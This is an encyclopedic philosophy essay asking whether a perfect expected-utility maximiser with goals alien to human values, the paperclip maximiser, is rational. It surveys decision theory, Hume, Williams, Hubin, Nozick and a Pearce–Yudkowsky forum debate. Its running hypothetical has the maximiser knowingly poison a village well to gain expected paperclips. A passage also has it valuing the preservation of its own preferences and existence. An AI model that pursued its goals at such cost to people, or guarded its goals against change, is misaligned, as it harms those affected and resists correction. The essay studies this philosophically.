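# Can an expected-utility maximiser with goals alien to human values be called rational?

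## What a maximiser does, and what "rational" can mean

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the available action with the greatest expected value by its own measure of value. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 gave the idea its modern form, and economists and philosophers have since treated it as the standard model of rational choice under uncertainty. The model places almost no limit on what the agent may value. It applies equally to a doctor who wants her patients to recover and to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent from writing on artificial intelligence whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

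Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is rational if it pursues its goal without error. Some hold that rationality governs only how an agent pursues its goals, while others hold that it also governs which goals an agent may have. Part of the dispute is substantive, and part arises because people use "rational" to mean several different things.

### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows for sure what an action will lead to. Decision theory deals with this using two sets of numbers, probabilities and utilities.

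A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is, and the probabilities of all the outcomes an action might have add up to 1. Decision theorists often treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so an agent who gives rain a probability of 0.6 is somewhat more confident of rain than of a dry day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the formalism does not require that reading. The probabilities could instead be objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

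A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Contemporary decision theorists typically use the word only for preference, whereas Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness. The preferences need not be selfish. A father who would rather die than let his child die assigns greater utility to the child's survival than to his own. A utility function assigns such a number to each outcome. An agent has one if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, for instance that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

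The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does A, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma applies the formula to someone deciding whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean, who thinks there is a 50% chance that her boat is seaworthy. For her, a year of sailing has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and a year at home has a utility of 100 either way. Sailing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so she should sail.

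(Decision theorists argue about what "if the agent does A" should mean where an action is evidence about something it cannot affect. In the cases below the rival readings give the same numbers.)

### The factory and the workshop

A paperclip maximiser can choose between two projects. It can build a factory, which has an 80% chance of producing 1,000 clips and a 20% chance of producing none. Either way, waste from the factory will poison the well of a nearby village, and the maximiser knows this. Or it can build a clean workshop, which will produce 700 clips for certain and harm nobody. Its utility function is simply the number of clips.

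| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected utility for the paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 80%: 1,000 clips, well poisoned; 20%: no clips, well poisoned | 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800 |
| Workshop | 100%: 700 clips, well clean | 1 × 700 = 700 |

It builds the factory, 800 against 700. The maximiser bears the villagers no ill will. Their water just has no place in its sum.

A second agent has exactly the same beliefs, including the 80% probability and the certainty about the well. She also values each clip at one unit, but she cares about the villagers and assigns minus 500 to a poisoned well. For her, the factory has an expected utility of 0.8 × (1,000 − 500) + 0.2 × (0 − 500) = 300 and the workshop still has 700, so she builds the workshop. Any penalty above 100 would lead her to the same choice. She and the paperclip maximiser agree on all the facts of the case and choose differently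 only because their utility functions differ.

Suppose, though, that a paperclip maximiser with the beliefs in the table builds the workshop. The villagers will be glad, but by its own measure the maximiser has made a mistake, because the workshop yields 100 fewer expected clips than the factory. The benefit to the villagers doesn't justify the choice, since the maximiser gives them no weight. A maximiser that builds the factory and, through bad luck, ends up with no clips has not made this kind of mistake, because the expected value already included the 20% chance of nothing. Thoma points out that an action can meet the standard of expected utility theory even if the agent never used the theory to choose it.

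The verdict depends on the agent's beliefs and its exact utility function. A maximiser who gave the factory only a 60% chance of success would expect 600 clips from it and should, by its own measure, build the workshop; the break-even point is 70%. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips also always prefers more clips to fewer, but each further clip adds a little less utility than the one before. Its expected utility is about 25.3 for the factory and 26.5 for the workshop, so it picks the workshop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which two utility functions rank the same three outcomes in the same order, but at a 60% chance of rain one favours taking an umbrella and the other favours leaving it at home.

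So the relative distances between utilities matter as well as their order, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If every utility in the table is doubled and increased by 50, the factory still scores higher, by 1,650 to 1,450. An observer who sees the workshop being built therefore cannot tell from that alone that an agent that values paperclips has made a mistake. The observer would also need to know how much the agent prefers 1,000 clips to 700, and what it believes about factories.

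### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a terminal goal. Philosophers also call terminal goals ends, final goals or intrinsic desires.

English blurs the distinction between instrumental and terminal values by using "want" for both. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia, who wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life. The sister has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If the drug were going to kill her, the same person would fight to keep it away from her. The wish to give penicillin therefore depends entirely on those probabilities, but the wish that she live does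 not depend on any further consequence.

For the paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the terminal goal and the factory is an instrumental one. If it became convinced that the factory's machines would never run, it would lose all interest in the factory but still want paperclips just as much. Instrumental goals change as beliefs change, even when the utility function is fixed. Poisoning the well is a side effect that the maximiser foresees but does not seek, so it is neither a terminal nor an instrumental goal.

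A utility function is alien here if it gives no intrinsic weight to anything humans value. An agent with such a function may still attach great instrumental importance to human concerns. If the factory could not run without the villagers' labour, the paperclip maximiser would guard their well for as long as it needed the workers. The same essay also describes an agent that maximises only its genetic fitness. It would eat even without having eating as a terminal goal, because it can see that starving agents leave few descendants. Decent treatment of the villagers is therefore weak evidence about what an agent ultimately wants.

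### Three senses of "rational"

One sense of "rational" is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Theorists often interpret the requirement to maximise expected utility as a precise version of this idea, which Thoma describes as taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". Rationality in this sense requires the paperclip maximiser to build the factory, but places no requirement on its goal of making paperclips.

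"Good means" is slightly ambiguous, because a means can be good given the agent's beliefs or good in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, which she believes is gin. Her action makes sense given her beliefs, but it will not get her a gin and tonic. Likewise, if the factory's steel were worthless and the maximiser did not know, building the factory would be a good means given its beliefs but useless in fact. If the probabilities in expected utility are the agent's own degrees of belief, the choice is assessed by those beliefs, and building the factory is still the right choice.

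In another sense, to be rational is to be coherent, which means that one's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together. Philosophers have recently called this structural rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. We can tell that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything about her cooking. A paperclip maximiser would be incoherent in a similar way if it intended to make as many clips as it could expect to, believed that it would do so only if it now intended to build a factory, but did not intend to build one.

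That also looks like a bad choice of means, and the two senses do overlap, but coherence covers more. It also applies to the beliefs about the eggs and to any circle of preferences, such as preferring 1,000 clips to 700, 700 to none, and none to 1,000. When we assess an agent's means, we take its goal as given, whereas a charge of incoherence is typically against a combination of attitudes and leaves open which of them is at fault. Coherence requires the factory-builder's attitudes to fit together, and as the example describes them, they do.

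In another sense, which philosophers call substantive rationality, to be rational is to respond correctly to normative reasons. These are considerations that count in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not they move the agent. Someone who calls it irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race, or to believe in astrology, means that there are strong reasons against doing so, and need not think the gambler or believer incoherent.

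Defenders of substantive rationality usually restrict it to reasons accessible to the agent. John Broome's example is Lois, who does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is hardly irrational if she does. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, also think the most promising account ties substantive rationality to reasons relative to the agent's evidence, though they see a difficulty in making this precise. The factory-builder does not have Lois's excuse, because it knows about the well. Substantive rationality requires the builder to give the villagers' need for water whatever weight that need has as a reason for the builder, and to give the prospect of more paperclips no more weight than it deserves.

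How much weight the villagers' need has, and whether it is a reason at all for an agent that does not care about them, depends on one's theory of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He is perfectly coherent if he intends to press it. He ought to intend this if what people ought to do depends on what would satisfy their strongest intrinsic desires, but presumably not if it depends on what is valuable independently of those desires.

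Both camps can use the same expected-value arithmetic. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood contrasts two approaches to rational choice. On the neo-Humean approach, rational choices maximise expected utility, understood as a measure of preference. On the neo-Aristotelian approach, they maximise the expectation of a certain kind of objective goodness. Suppose each paperclip does some fixed, small amount of good. The factory offers 100 more expected paperclips than the workshop, so the neo-Aristotelian approach favours the workshop if the harm of a poisoned well outweighs the good of 100 paperclips.

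Some philosophers, Broome among them, keep the word "rational" for coherence and would describe a failure to respond to reasons in other terms.

### Irrational, immoral, unintelligent, arational

An irrational agent falls short of some standard of rationality that applies to it, which is a different failing from immorality. Someone who calls the factory-builder immoral means that it wrongs the villagers, and can consistently add that it is as rational as anyone. Moral philosophers have found it troubling that an agent could be both immoral and rational. If practical rationality were only a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends, a person whose ends gave her no reason to act morally on some occasion could refuse to do so without being irrational.

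Calling an agent unintelligent is a criticism of its ability. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes intelligence as an engine that steers the future into some regions rather than others. On that picture, an unintelligent agent steers badly because it cannot foresee what its actions will do or cannot think of better ones. The factory-builder may steer very well. More ordinary agents can also have intelligence or rationality without the other. A dull agent may choose sensibly between the only two plans it thought of, while a brilliant one may judge correctly which plan best serves its goals and then fail to carry it out.

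Something is arational if it cannot be assessed as rational or irrational. Digestion and the weather are arational, and so is a flood, even one that poisons a well. One point in dispute is whether the paperclip maximiser is also arational or can be assessed for rationality as people can.

### The question

Suppose an agent's utility function gives no intrinsic weight to anything humans value. Its beliefs fit its evidence, its preferences are coherent, and it takes the action with the greatest expected utility. We can't fault its coherence or its choice of means. Can its goals still make its choice irrational?

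Instrumentalists, many of whom trace their view to David Hume, hold that a maximiser's goal cannot make its choice irrational, because rationality judges the choice of means and never terminal goals. Other philosophers argue that a paperclip maximiser is neither rational nor irrational, because it merely computes an action. Those who believe that some ends are irrational in themselves think the choice can be irrational however well the agent pursues its end. Kantians also think the choice can be irrational, but because they hold that reason commits every agent to certain ends, whatever else the agent wants.

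## The view that rationality judges only means

Instrumentalists take an argument from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argues there that reason and passion can never oppose each other. Many earlier philosophers had described the two as rivals for control of a person, and had praised people in whom reason wins. Hume uses "passion" for desires as well as emotions, so a paperclip maximiser's desire for paperclips would count as a passion.

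### Hume's argument

Hume holds that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or infers from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what single payment will clear them, so arithmetic affects his actions only by informing a judgement about cause and effect. That judgement affects them only because he cares about paying his debt. If we were indifferent to both a cause and its effect, the connection between them could not move us. Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action. It cannot prevent one either, because only a contrary impulse can restrain an impulse, and if reason could supply a contrary impulse, it could also produce actions by itself.

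He then gives another argument, which bears more directly on alien goals:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it is contrary to truth, as an idea is when it fails to match the thing it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing. An angry man is simply in a certain state, just as he may be thirsty or more than five feet tall.
3. A passion therefore cannot fail to match anything, and so cannot be false.
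4. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

By this argument the desire for paperclips is not a mistake, because wanting them involves no claim that could be false. If the maximiser believed that paperclips were the most valuable things in the universe, we could argue with it about whether that was true, but it can want paperclips without believing that.

Hume accepts the consequences. He says it would not be contrary to reason for him to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, or to prefer what he knows to be his lesser good to his greater. The first preference would be monstrously selfish and the second absurdly selfless. Hume thinks reasoning cannot decide between them, so he is not recommending self-interest.

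Hume accepts that people can call a passion unreasonable in two kinds of case. The passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. Or someone acting on a passion may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he adds, strictly speaking the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. He may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that it won't. A paperclip maximiser could make both kinds of mistake. It might try to protect a warehouse of clips that has already burned down, or order wire too thick for its machines. Correcting these errors would change its plans but not its desire for paperclips.

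Hume also explains why his view sounds wrong to so many people. Some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, can guide what we do with hardly any felt emotion. Reasoning is calm too, so we mistake these desires for reason. If he is right, someone who finds the factory-builder irrational may be mistaking her own calm concern about the villagers for a conclusion of reason.

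The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept. We are usually angry *at* someone, and a desire for paperclips is a desire that there be paperclips, which seems to represent a way the world might be. Later Humeans, including Michael Smith, usually grant this and rely on a different contrast between beliefs and desires. Suppose a warehouse holds 700 clips. An agent's belief that it holds 1,000 is wrong and ought to change, but nothing is wrong with a desire that it hold 1,000, which the agent can satisfy by adding 300 clips. This argument reaches Hume's conclusion without the premise that passions represent nothing. An opponent can still reply that desires are subject to a different standard, such as whether their objects are worth wanting.

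### Whether Hume accepted a norm of means

Instrumentalists also hold that an agent who neglects the means to its terminal goals is irrational. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought so too.

Hume's two exceptions cover only agents who have made a mistake. In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Paul Russell discusses a possibility that Hume seems to have overlooked, which Christine Korsgaard calls "true irrationality". An agent may know of a sufficient and readily available means to her end and still not take it. For example, a paperclip maximiser might believe that building the factory is the best way to make paperclips, yet never build it. All its beliefs may be true, so neither of Hume's exceptions applies.

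Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume would have seen no fault in such an agent. Both of Hume's arguments, if valid, establish that there is no practical reasoning, including means-end reasoning. Millgram's example is a man who wants a persimmon, works out that he can get one from the top of the refrigerator, has no competing desires, and still does not come to want to fetch it. On this reading of Hume, he isn't irrational. Most people's desires do respond to what they learn about means, but only because people happen to be built that way. Millgram thinks Hume's remark that reason is "the slave of the passions" fits this reading better, since a slave brings information to its masters and does not tell them what to do with it.

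Millgram also explains why Hume found his premises natural. Hume took ideas to be something like pictures in the mind, and he distinguished belief from imagining by vividness. On this view, a faint picture of a golden mountain is a fancy, and a vivid one is the belief that the mountain exists. *Wanting* a golden mountain doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. If desire were more vivid than belief, piling up evidence would eventually turn the belief into a desire. If desire came between fancy and belief, a fancy that grew more vivid would become a desire before it became a belief. Hume therefore had to say that desires are not pictures of anything, which put them out of the reach of reasoning as he understood it. Philosophers have long since given up this theory of ideas, and Millgram concludes that modern instrumentalists cannot use the arguments that depend on it.

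Korsgaard (2008) also doubts that a norm requiring people to take the means to their ends can be found in Hume. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she objects that the empiricist tradition cannot explain how such a norm could guide anyone. She argues on Kantian grounds that people are required to take the means to their ends only if some ends are required too.

*Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument* (Radcliffe 1997) defends the traditional reading. Kant held that whoever wills an end must, if rational, will the necessary means within her power. Radcliffe argues that an instrumentalist theory need not take this form. It can hold that reason's only practical function is to inform agents of the means to their ends, and that something other than reason fixes the ends. She cites Hume's remark, in a passage on animal intelligence, that people "are guided by reason and design" when they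 adapt means to ends. *Hume and practical reason* (Kong 2013) also rejects the sceptical reading, arguing that it would leave Hume unable to justify part of his own political thought.

On either reading, Hume gives us no grounds for calling the desire for paperclips irrational, but if Millgram is right, he gives us none for calling the factory-builder rational either. On Millgram's reading, a maximiser that knew the factory would make more paperclips and built the workshop anyway would be no less rational. To say that the factory-builder chose correctly, we need a norm for choosing means, and we may have to find it outside Hume. Some present-day Humeans do without one. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, keeps the idea that what an agent ought to do depends on desire, but is sceptical of this instrumental norm.

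### Reasons and existing motivations

Twentieth-century writers who took up Hume's view mostly assumed that reason does require us to choose the right means to our ends. Critics had complained that Bertrand Russell ignored the part emotion plays in human affairs. In the preface to his 1954 book on ethics and politics, he replied that reason means "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and has nothing to do with choosing the end. He quoted Hume's line about the slave of the passions and fully endorsed it. He thought that desires and emotions cause our actions and that reason only regulates them. The economist Herbert Simon took the same position in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), where he compared reason to a gun for hire that will serve good goals or bad ones. Simon doubted that real people could do the calculations needed to maximise expected utility, so one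 can be neutral about ends without thinking that people are maximisers.

Russell and Simon state the view more than they argue for it. Before attacking it in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram explained its appeal, which is that it is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do except a goal the agent already has. Bernard Williams had already developed a similar thought into an argument about reasons.

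Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the statement that someone has a reason to do something. The statement is false on the internal reading unless the action would serve some motivation the person has, but it can be true on the external reading whatever motivates them. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If they told him that he had a reason to enlist, they would mean it externally, because they would not take it back on learning that no sound reasoning from what he cares about could lead him to enlist.

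Williams doubts that any external statement is true. If something is a reason for acting, someone must be able to act for that reason, and it will then help to explain what she does. But only something that motivates a person can explain her intentional actions. If the family tradition was a reason for Owen all along, it was a reason even when it did not motivate him at all.

Williams grants that Owen might come to believe that the tradition was a reason, and that this belief would move him, but asks how Owen could acquire it. A stirring speech might persuade him, but the defender of external reasons needs Owen to come to believe it because he has considered the matter correctly. If Owen could reason soundly from his existing motivations to enlisting, he had an internal reason to enlist from the start. Otherwise, he has nothing to deliberate from, and Williams sees no way for his change of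 heart to be rational.

Williams describes deliberation as much more than finding means. It includes scheduling projects so that one can carry them all out, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagining an outcome so vividly that one loses the desire for it or acquires a new one. So Williams is not an instrumentalist in the narrowest sense, and he says that we can define notions of rationality that are not purely means-end. He denies only that an action can be rational for someone if it has no relation to what already motivates her.

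These wider forms of deliberation make little difference to the factory-builder. An agent with a single goal has no other aim to weigh against it. The builder could still reconsider the factory if the odds worsened, or ask whether there was time to build the workshop as well. It could picture the villagers at their well in perfect detail, but its utility would still depend only on the number of paperclips. It cannot reason soundly from wanting paperclips to wanting the villagers to have clean water for its own sake. By Williams's test, their thirst gives the builder no reason to spare the well, unless sparing it would produce more paperclips.

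Williams warns that we rarely know that a human being truly lacks a desire. When a patient insists that he has no interest in his health, we may still say that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. We can't assume a hidden desire in the paperclip maximiser, since by stipulation it wants only paperclips.

This view still leaves room for plenty of other criticisms. Williams thinks we can sensibly tell someone that he is cruel or selfish, or that things would be much nicer if he had different motivations. But if we call him irrational after dropping any claim about what his own motivations support, Williams regards that as "bluff". The villagers could correctly call the factory-builder ruthless and dangerous without showing that it had reasoned badly.

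Interpreters disagree about how this argument works. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* identifies four versions of the standard interpretation, finds weaknesses in all of them and proposes another. Opponents can also cite Williams's remark that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. If so, perhaps an agent could come to care about the villagers by seeing the situation correctly, even though none of its earlier motivations led it there. Williams thinks the opponent must explain what would make this way of seeing it correct. An opponent who already believes that the villagers' need is a reason for everyone will think that this need is the explanation.

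### What is special about Humeanism

In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) separates two claims that people tend to treat as one. Pure instrumentalism is the claim that anyone with a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The thesis of desire-based reasons is the claim that an agent's reasons come ultimately from her own desires, cares and values. Hubin thinks pure instrumentalism should be uncontroversial, and he interprets Kant as committed to it. Humeans and their critics disagree instead about where reasons come from.

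Some cases make pure instrumentalism look false. A hiker who has run out of water in the desert has a reason to drink a cold ale, and the Devil offers her one in exchange for her child's soul. She seems to have no reason at all to accept. Hubin's preferred answer is that she does have a reason, but her reasons for refusing outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it would be misleading. An alternative answer is that she never had a reason to get the ale in *that* way, so the Devil is not offering her a means to her end.

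Both answers rely on the hiker's caring about something besides ale. If the Devil offered a paperclip maximiser a crate of clips in exchange for a child's soul, it would have no other concern to outweigh its reason to accept, and no objection to getting clips that way. This may be part of why the maximiser seems unreasonable, because we are used to agents whose other concerns limit how they pursue each goal.

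Humeans often claim a special advantage for their theory because it ties reasons to what actually moves people. Korsgaard pointed out that every theory can claim something similar, by saying that a rational person is moved by whatever that theory counts as a reason. Hubin accepts this and looks for the difference between the theories in how an agent can respond to criticism. If we tell the factory-builder that it is immoral, it can ask why it should care about morality. Hubin suggests that critics of Humeanism then want a stronger criticism, so they call the builder irrational. But if they define rationality so that it requires concern for the villagers, the builder can just as easily ask why it should care about rationality.

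Suppose a maximiser has built the workshop, and we tell it that the factory would have produced 100 more expected clips. It can't answer that it doesn't care about clips. Hubin calls this kind of criticism "unshruggable". The agent might still be unmoved, but it would then be failing to respond to its own values, which is a different defect from not sharing someone else's.

Hubin has found a real difference, but a criticism may still be true even if the agent can dismiss it. A man who has no interest in evidence may not care when we tell him that his belief in astrology is irrational, but most of us will still think it is. A Humean has to explain why desires should be any different. The most promising explanation is still the one that Smith and others drew from Hume, that beliefs are supposed to match the world and desires are not.

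Critics also suspect that a norm whose content comes from the agent's desires isn't really a norm. Hubin's later defence of the instrumental norm, *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), opens with the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and so orders his subject to do only what he is about to do anyway. The instrumental norm is more demanding than the king's orders, since a paperclip maximiser that built the workshop would have violated it.

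In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that the utility-maximisation model has no test of whether a final end is rational, apart from its usefulness for some further end. The model treats reason as a means to our ends, whatever they are, though reasoning may also help us discover what we genuinely want and may bring new ends to our attention. Piper calls the claim that there is no further test the negative utility-maximisation thesis. She attributes it to Hume, along with the positive thesis that acting rationally is using reason successfully to achieve one's ends, so she does not share Millgram's reading. She also discusses Harry Frankfurt, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Williams, and finds no independent test of ends in their work.

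Instrumentalists can agree with all of this and deny that anything is missing. But their view has an unwelcome consequence that is easy to overlook when the example is an agent as strange as a paperclip maximiser. The woman who builds the workshop for the villagers' sake cannot claim that reason supports her concern for them any more than it supports the maximiser's desire for clips, because if reason cannot condemn terminal goals, it cannot vindicate them either.

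The mathematics of expected utility does not imply that rationality judges only means. Hubin mentions Stephen Darwall's argument that the formal theory would keep all its force if something other than desire determined the ranking of outcomes. Utilities would then measure how *preferable* each outcome was, as they do on the neo-Aristotelian approach that Wedgwood describes. Final ends are exempt from rational assessment only if utility measures what the agent happens to want.

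### Nozick's further conditions

Robert Nozick took a position between Hume and his critics in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He treated instrumental rationality as the default theory because every theory of rationality includes it. Hubin cites his observation that most anti-Humeans accept Humean reasons as one kind of reason. But Nozick thought rationality involved more than instrumental rationality, and he proposed further conditions on an agent's preferences. Most of these concern how the preferences fit together and how the agent regards them, and they do not prescribe goals such as human welfare.

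Nozick starts from the coherence that decision theory requires, which the paperclip maximiser has by definition. He thought that a rational agent would not pursue a goal it knew to be impossible, and making paperclips is possible. He also required that an agent who prefers one thing to another should prefer having that preference. A maximiser that stopped wanting paperclips would probably make fewer of them, so it has good reason to want to keep its preference, unless someone offers it enough paperclips in exchange for giving up that preference.

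A harder condition for the maximiser to meet is that a rational agent prefers, other things being equal, to have coherent preferences, and wants whatever it needs to have them and act on them. The maximiser would normally want these things as means, because incoherent preferences would lead it to waste wire and it can't make clips if it no longer exists. It would let itself be melted down for one extra clip if that gave the highest total, but "other things being equal" allows for this, as it does for a father who would die to save his child.

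But suppose the maximiser has made its last paperclip, so the total will be the same whether or not its preferences stay coherent. Other things are now equal, and an agent that cares only about paperclips will be indifferent. Read strictly, Nozick's condition requires a preference for coherence, so the paperclip maximiser fails it.

We can repair this by giving the agent a bonus of 0.1 units of utility for having coherent preferences. It gets the bonus whichever project it chooses, so the factory scores 800.1 and the workshop 700.1, and the agent still chooses the factory and poisons the well. It is no longer strictly a paperclip maximiser, because it also values coherence, but the villagers are no better off. We could add similar bonuses for the agent's survival and its ability to think.

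Conditions like these cannot distinguish the maximiser from a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover. If we replace "recovered patients" with "paperclips" throughout a description of her preferences, they remain as coherent as before, and she can endorse them just as firmly. To fault the maximiser but not the doctor, we would need a condition on what they want. Broome argues that even the coherence requirement depends on judgements about what it is rational to want.

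## The claim that a paperclip maximiser only computes an action

In 2013, the philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns for an end to suffering in all sentient life, proposed a condition on what a rational agent may want. He was commenting on the *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide that Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 had posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and an early writer on the dangers of highly capable AI, replied that a paperclip maximiser makes no judgement about what is worth wanting, and so cannot get one wrong.

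### Jane's hamburger

In one of the FAQ's examples, Jane is choosing a main course at a new restaurant. Almost any chef can make an edible hamburger. The monkfish will be wonderful if the chef is good and terrible if not, and Jane has no idea how likely the chef is to be good. She can at least rule out going hungry, because the hamburger is better than nothing whoever is cooking. Pearce objected that Jane is irrational to choose the hamburger because she ignores the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He held that a rational agent takes a "God's eye point-of-view" and gives impartial weight to every being's perspective.

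Another commenter, Larks, answered that LessWrong used "rationality" to mean getting what you want and believing what is true, and that neither tells you what to want. This makes the dispute look like one about the meaning of a word, but the FAQ's wording was less clear. It quotes a textbook by Martin Peterson, who calls a decision rational if and only if the agent chooses to do what she has most reason to do at the time. If the cow's suffering is a reason for Jane whatever she happens to want, Peterson's definition supports Pearce. A few lines later, crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe rational decisions as based on our preferences, which supports Larks.

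Pearce based his case on what an ideal agent would know, not on a definition. The FAQ says that normative decision theory studies the choices of an ideal agent with infinite computing power, and Pearce thought that such an agent would represent the whole world accurately, including the cow's terror and what that terror is like for the cow. Jane's wish for a burger seems more important to her because it is vivid and close, just as a nearby house looks bigger than a distant mountain. Natural selection gave us this bias because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it is no guide to which preferences are stronger. Pearce concluded that an agent who saw every perspective equally clearly would not put her own weak preference before someone else's much stronger one. He also thought that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it.

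Instrumentalists cannot dismiss Pearce's argument as easily as a bare rule that rational people must be kind. Hume allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, and Pearce claims that selfish preferences rest on something like one. But Jane need not believe anything false. As Yudkowsky pointed out, she does not think that she is special. She may know all about the cow and simply work out how to eat the most burgers.

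### Prediction and output

Pearce described how a human being might come to value paperclips above everything else, either through electrodes in the brain's reward centres or through indoctrination and a promise of paradise for faithful clip-makers. A commenter called Sarokrae objected that such a person would really want the pleasure or the paradise, and that the person's interest in paperclips would fade if someone rewired the electrodes.

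Yudkowsky agreed, and described a different design. The agent has a model of the world that predicts what each available action would lead to. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, and revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule as it makes observations. It then takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The design includes no pleasure in paperclips and no belief that they are valuable. The agent is an expected-utility maximiser in the usual sense, but Yudkowsky refused to call it one because he did not want Pearce to imagine an agent that looks for whatever has the most "utility" and decides that paperclips have it.

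This agent compares how many clips it predicts the factory and the workshop would each make, and builds the factory. Its model may include a lot of information about the villagers' thirst. But the agent never considers whether 100 clips are worth a poisoned well, so it doesn't reach a wrong answer to that question.

Yudkowsky thought that Pearce could rule out a paperclip maximiser only by showing that a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, could not answer certain factual questions: how many paperclips an action would lead to, which plans would lead to unusually many, and which possible minds would be good at working this out. If it can answer them, an engineer can connect the answers to whatever moves its machinery, and the result is a paperclip maximiser.

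Pearce also needed to explain how understanding could change what such an agent does. One commenter in the thread replied that there must be "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", however the mind is constructed. Yudkowsky complained that Pearce was certain that happiness must motivate every mind, yet could not lay out the decision procedure step by step. The factory-builder, for example, has no part of its program that lowers the factory's score because the villagers are thirsty, so their thirst can't affect its choice. An engineer could add such a part, but the agent would then be more like the woman who subtracts 500 for a poisoned well.

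This is a good argument against the claim that understanding suffering must change the behaviour of every possible mind. It is weaker against Pearce's original claim, which was about *rational* minds. He could accept that a mind might understand suffering without changing its behaviour, and say that such a mind is not rational.

### Understanding agony

Pearce argued that the maximiser is flawed because it does not understand suffering. Yudkowsky took understanding to be the ability to predict. On his view, the maximiser could know exactly how much a person wants to be happy, and even why philosophers write papers about how hard happiness is to describe, without feeling happy or sympathetic. Similarly, he knew exactly why a villain in his own fiction wanted to kill people, but felt no such urge himself. Another commenter, shminux, said that psychopaths understand other people's feelings very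 well but do not share them.

Pearce replied that psychopaths do lack some understanding, because they have not grasped that they seem to be at the centre of the world only from their own perspective. This reply risks making his claim empty. If indifference to torture is enough to prove that someone has not understood it, no example could show that a person understood it and didn't care.

A participant called ArisKatsaris said that people who build empathy into "understanding" disagree with their opponents only about what the word means. Pearce had a better answer. Someone who could predict a bat's every movement would still not know what echolocation is like for the bat, so there seems to be more to know than how things will behave. Similarly, an agent that has never felt pain might know which injuries make the villagers cry out without knowing that pain hurts. One commenter asked how an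 agent without this knowledge could work out that hurting people is wrong.

Yudkowsky replied that if people know what an experience is like only when it motivates them as it motivates the one who has it, then Pearce does not know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser, since otherwise he would be making paperclips. Few of us would call him less rational for that. Pearce doubted the parallel because he saw no evidence that anything could feel valuable independently of pleasure and pain, and he asked how anything could matter without them. He may be right, but that is a claim about what is valuable, and he was supposed to derive such claims from facts that any accurate observer would have to accept.

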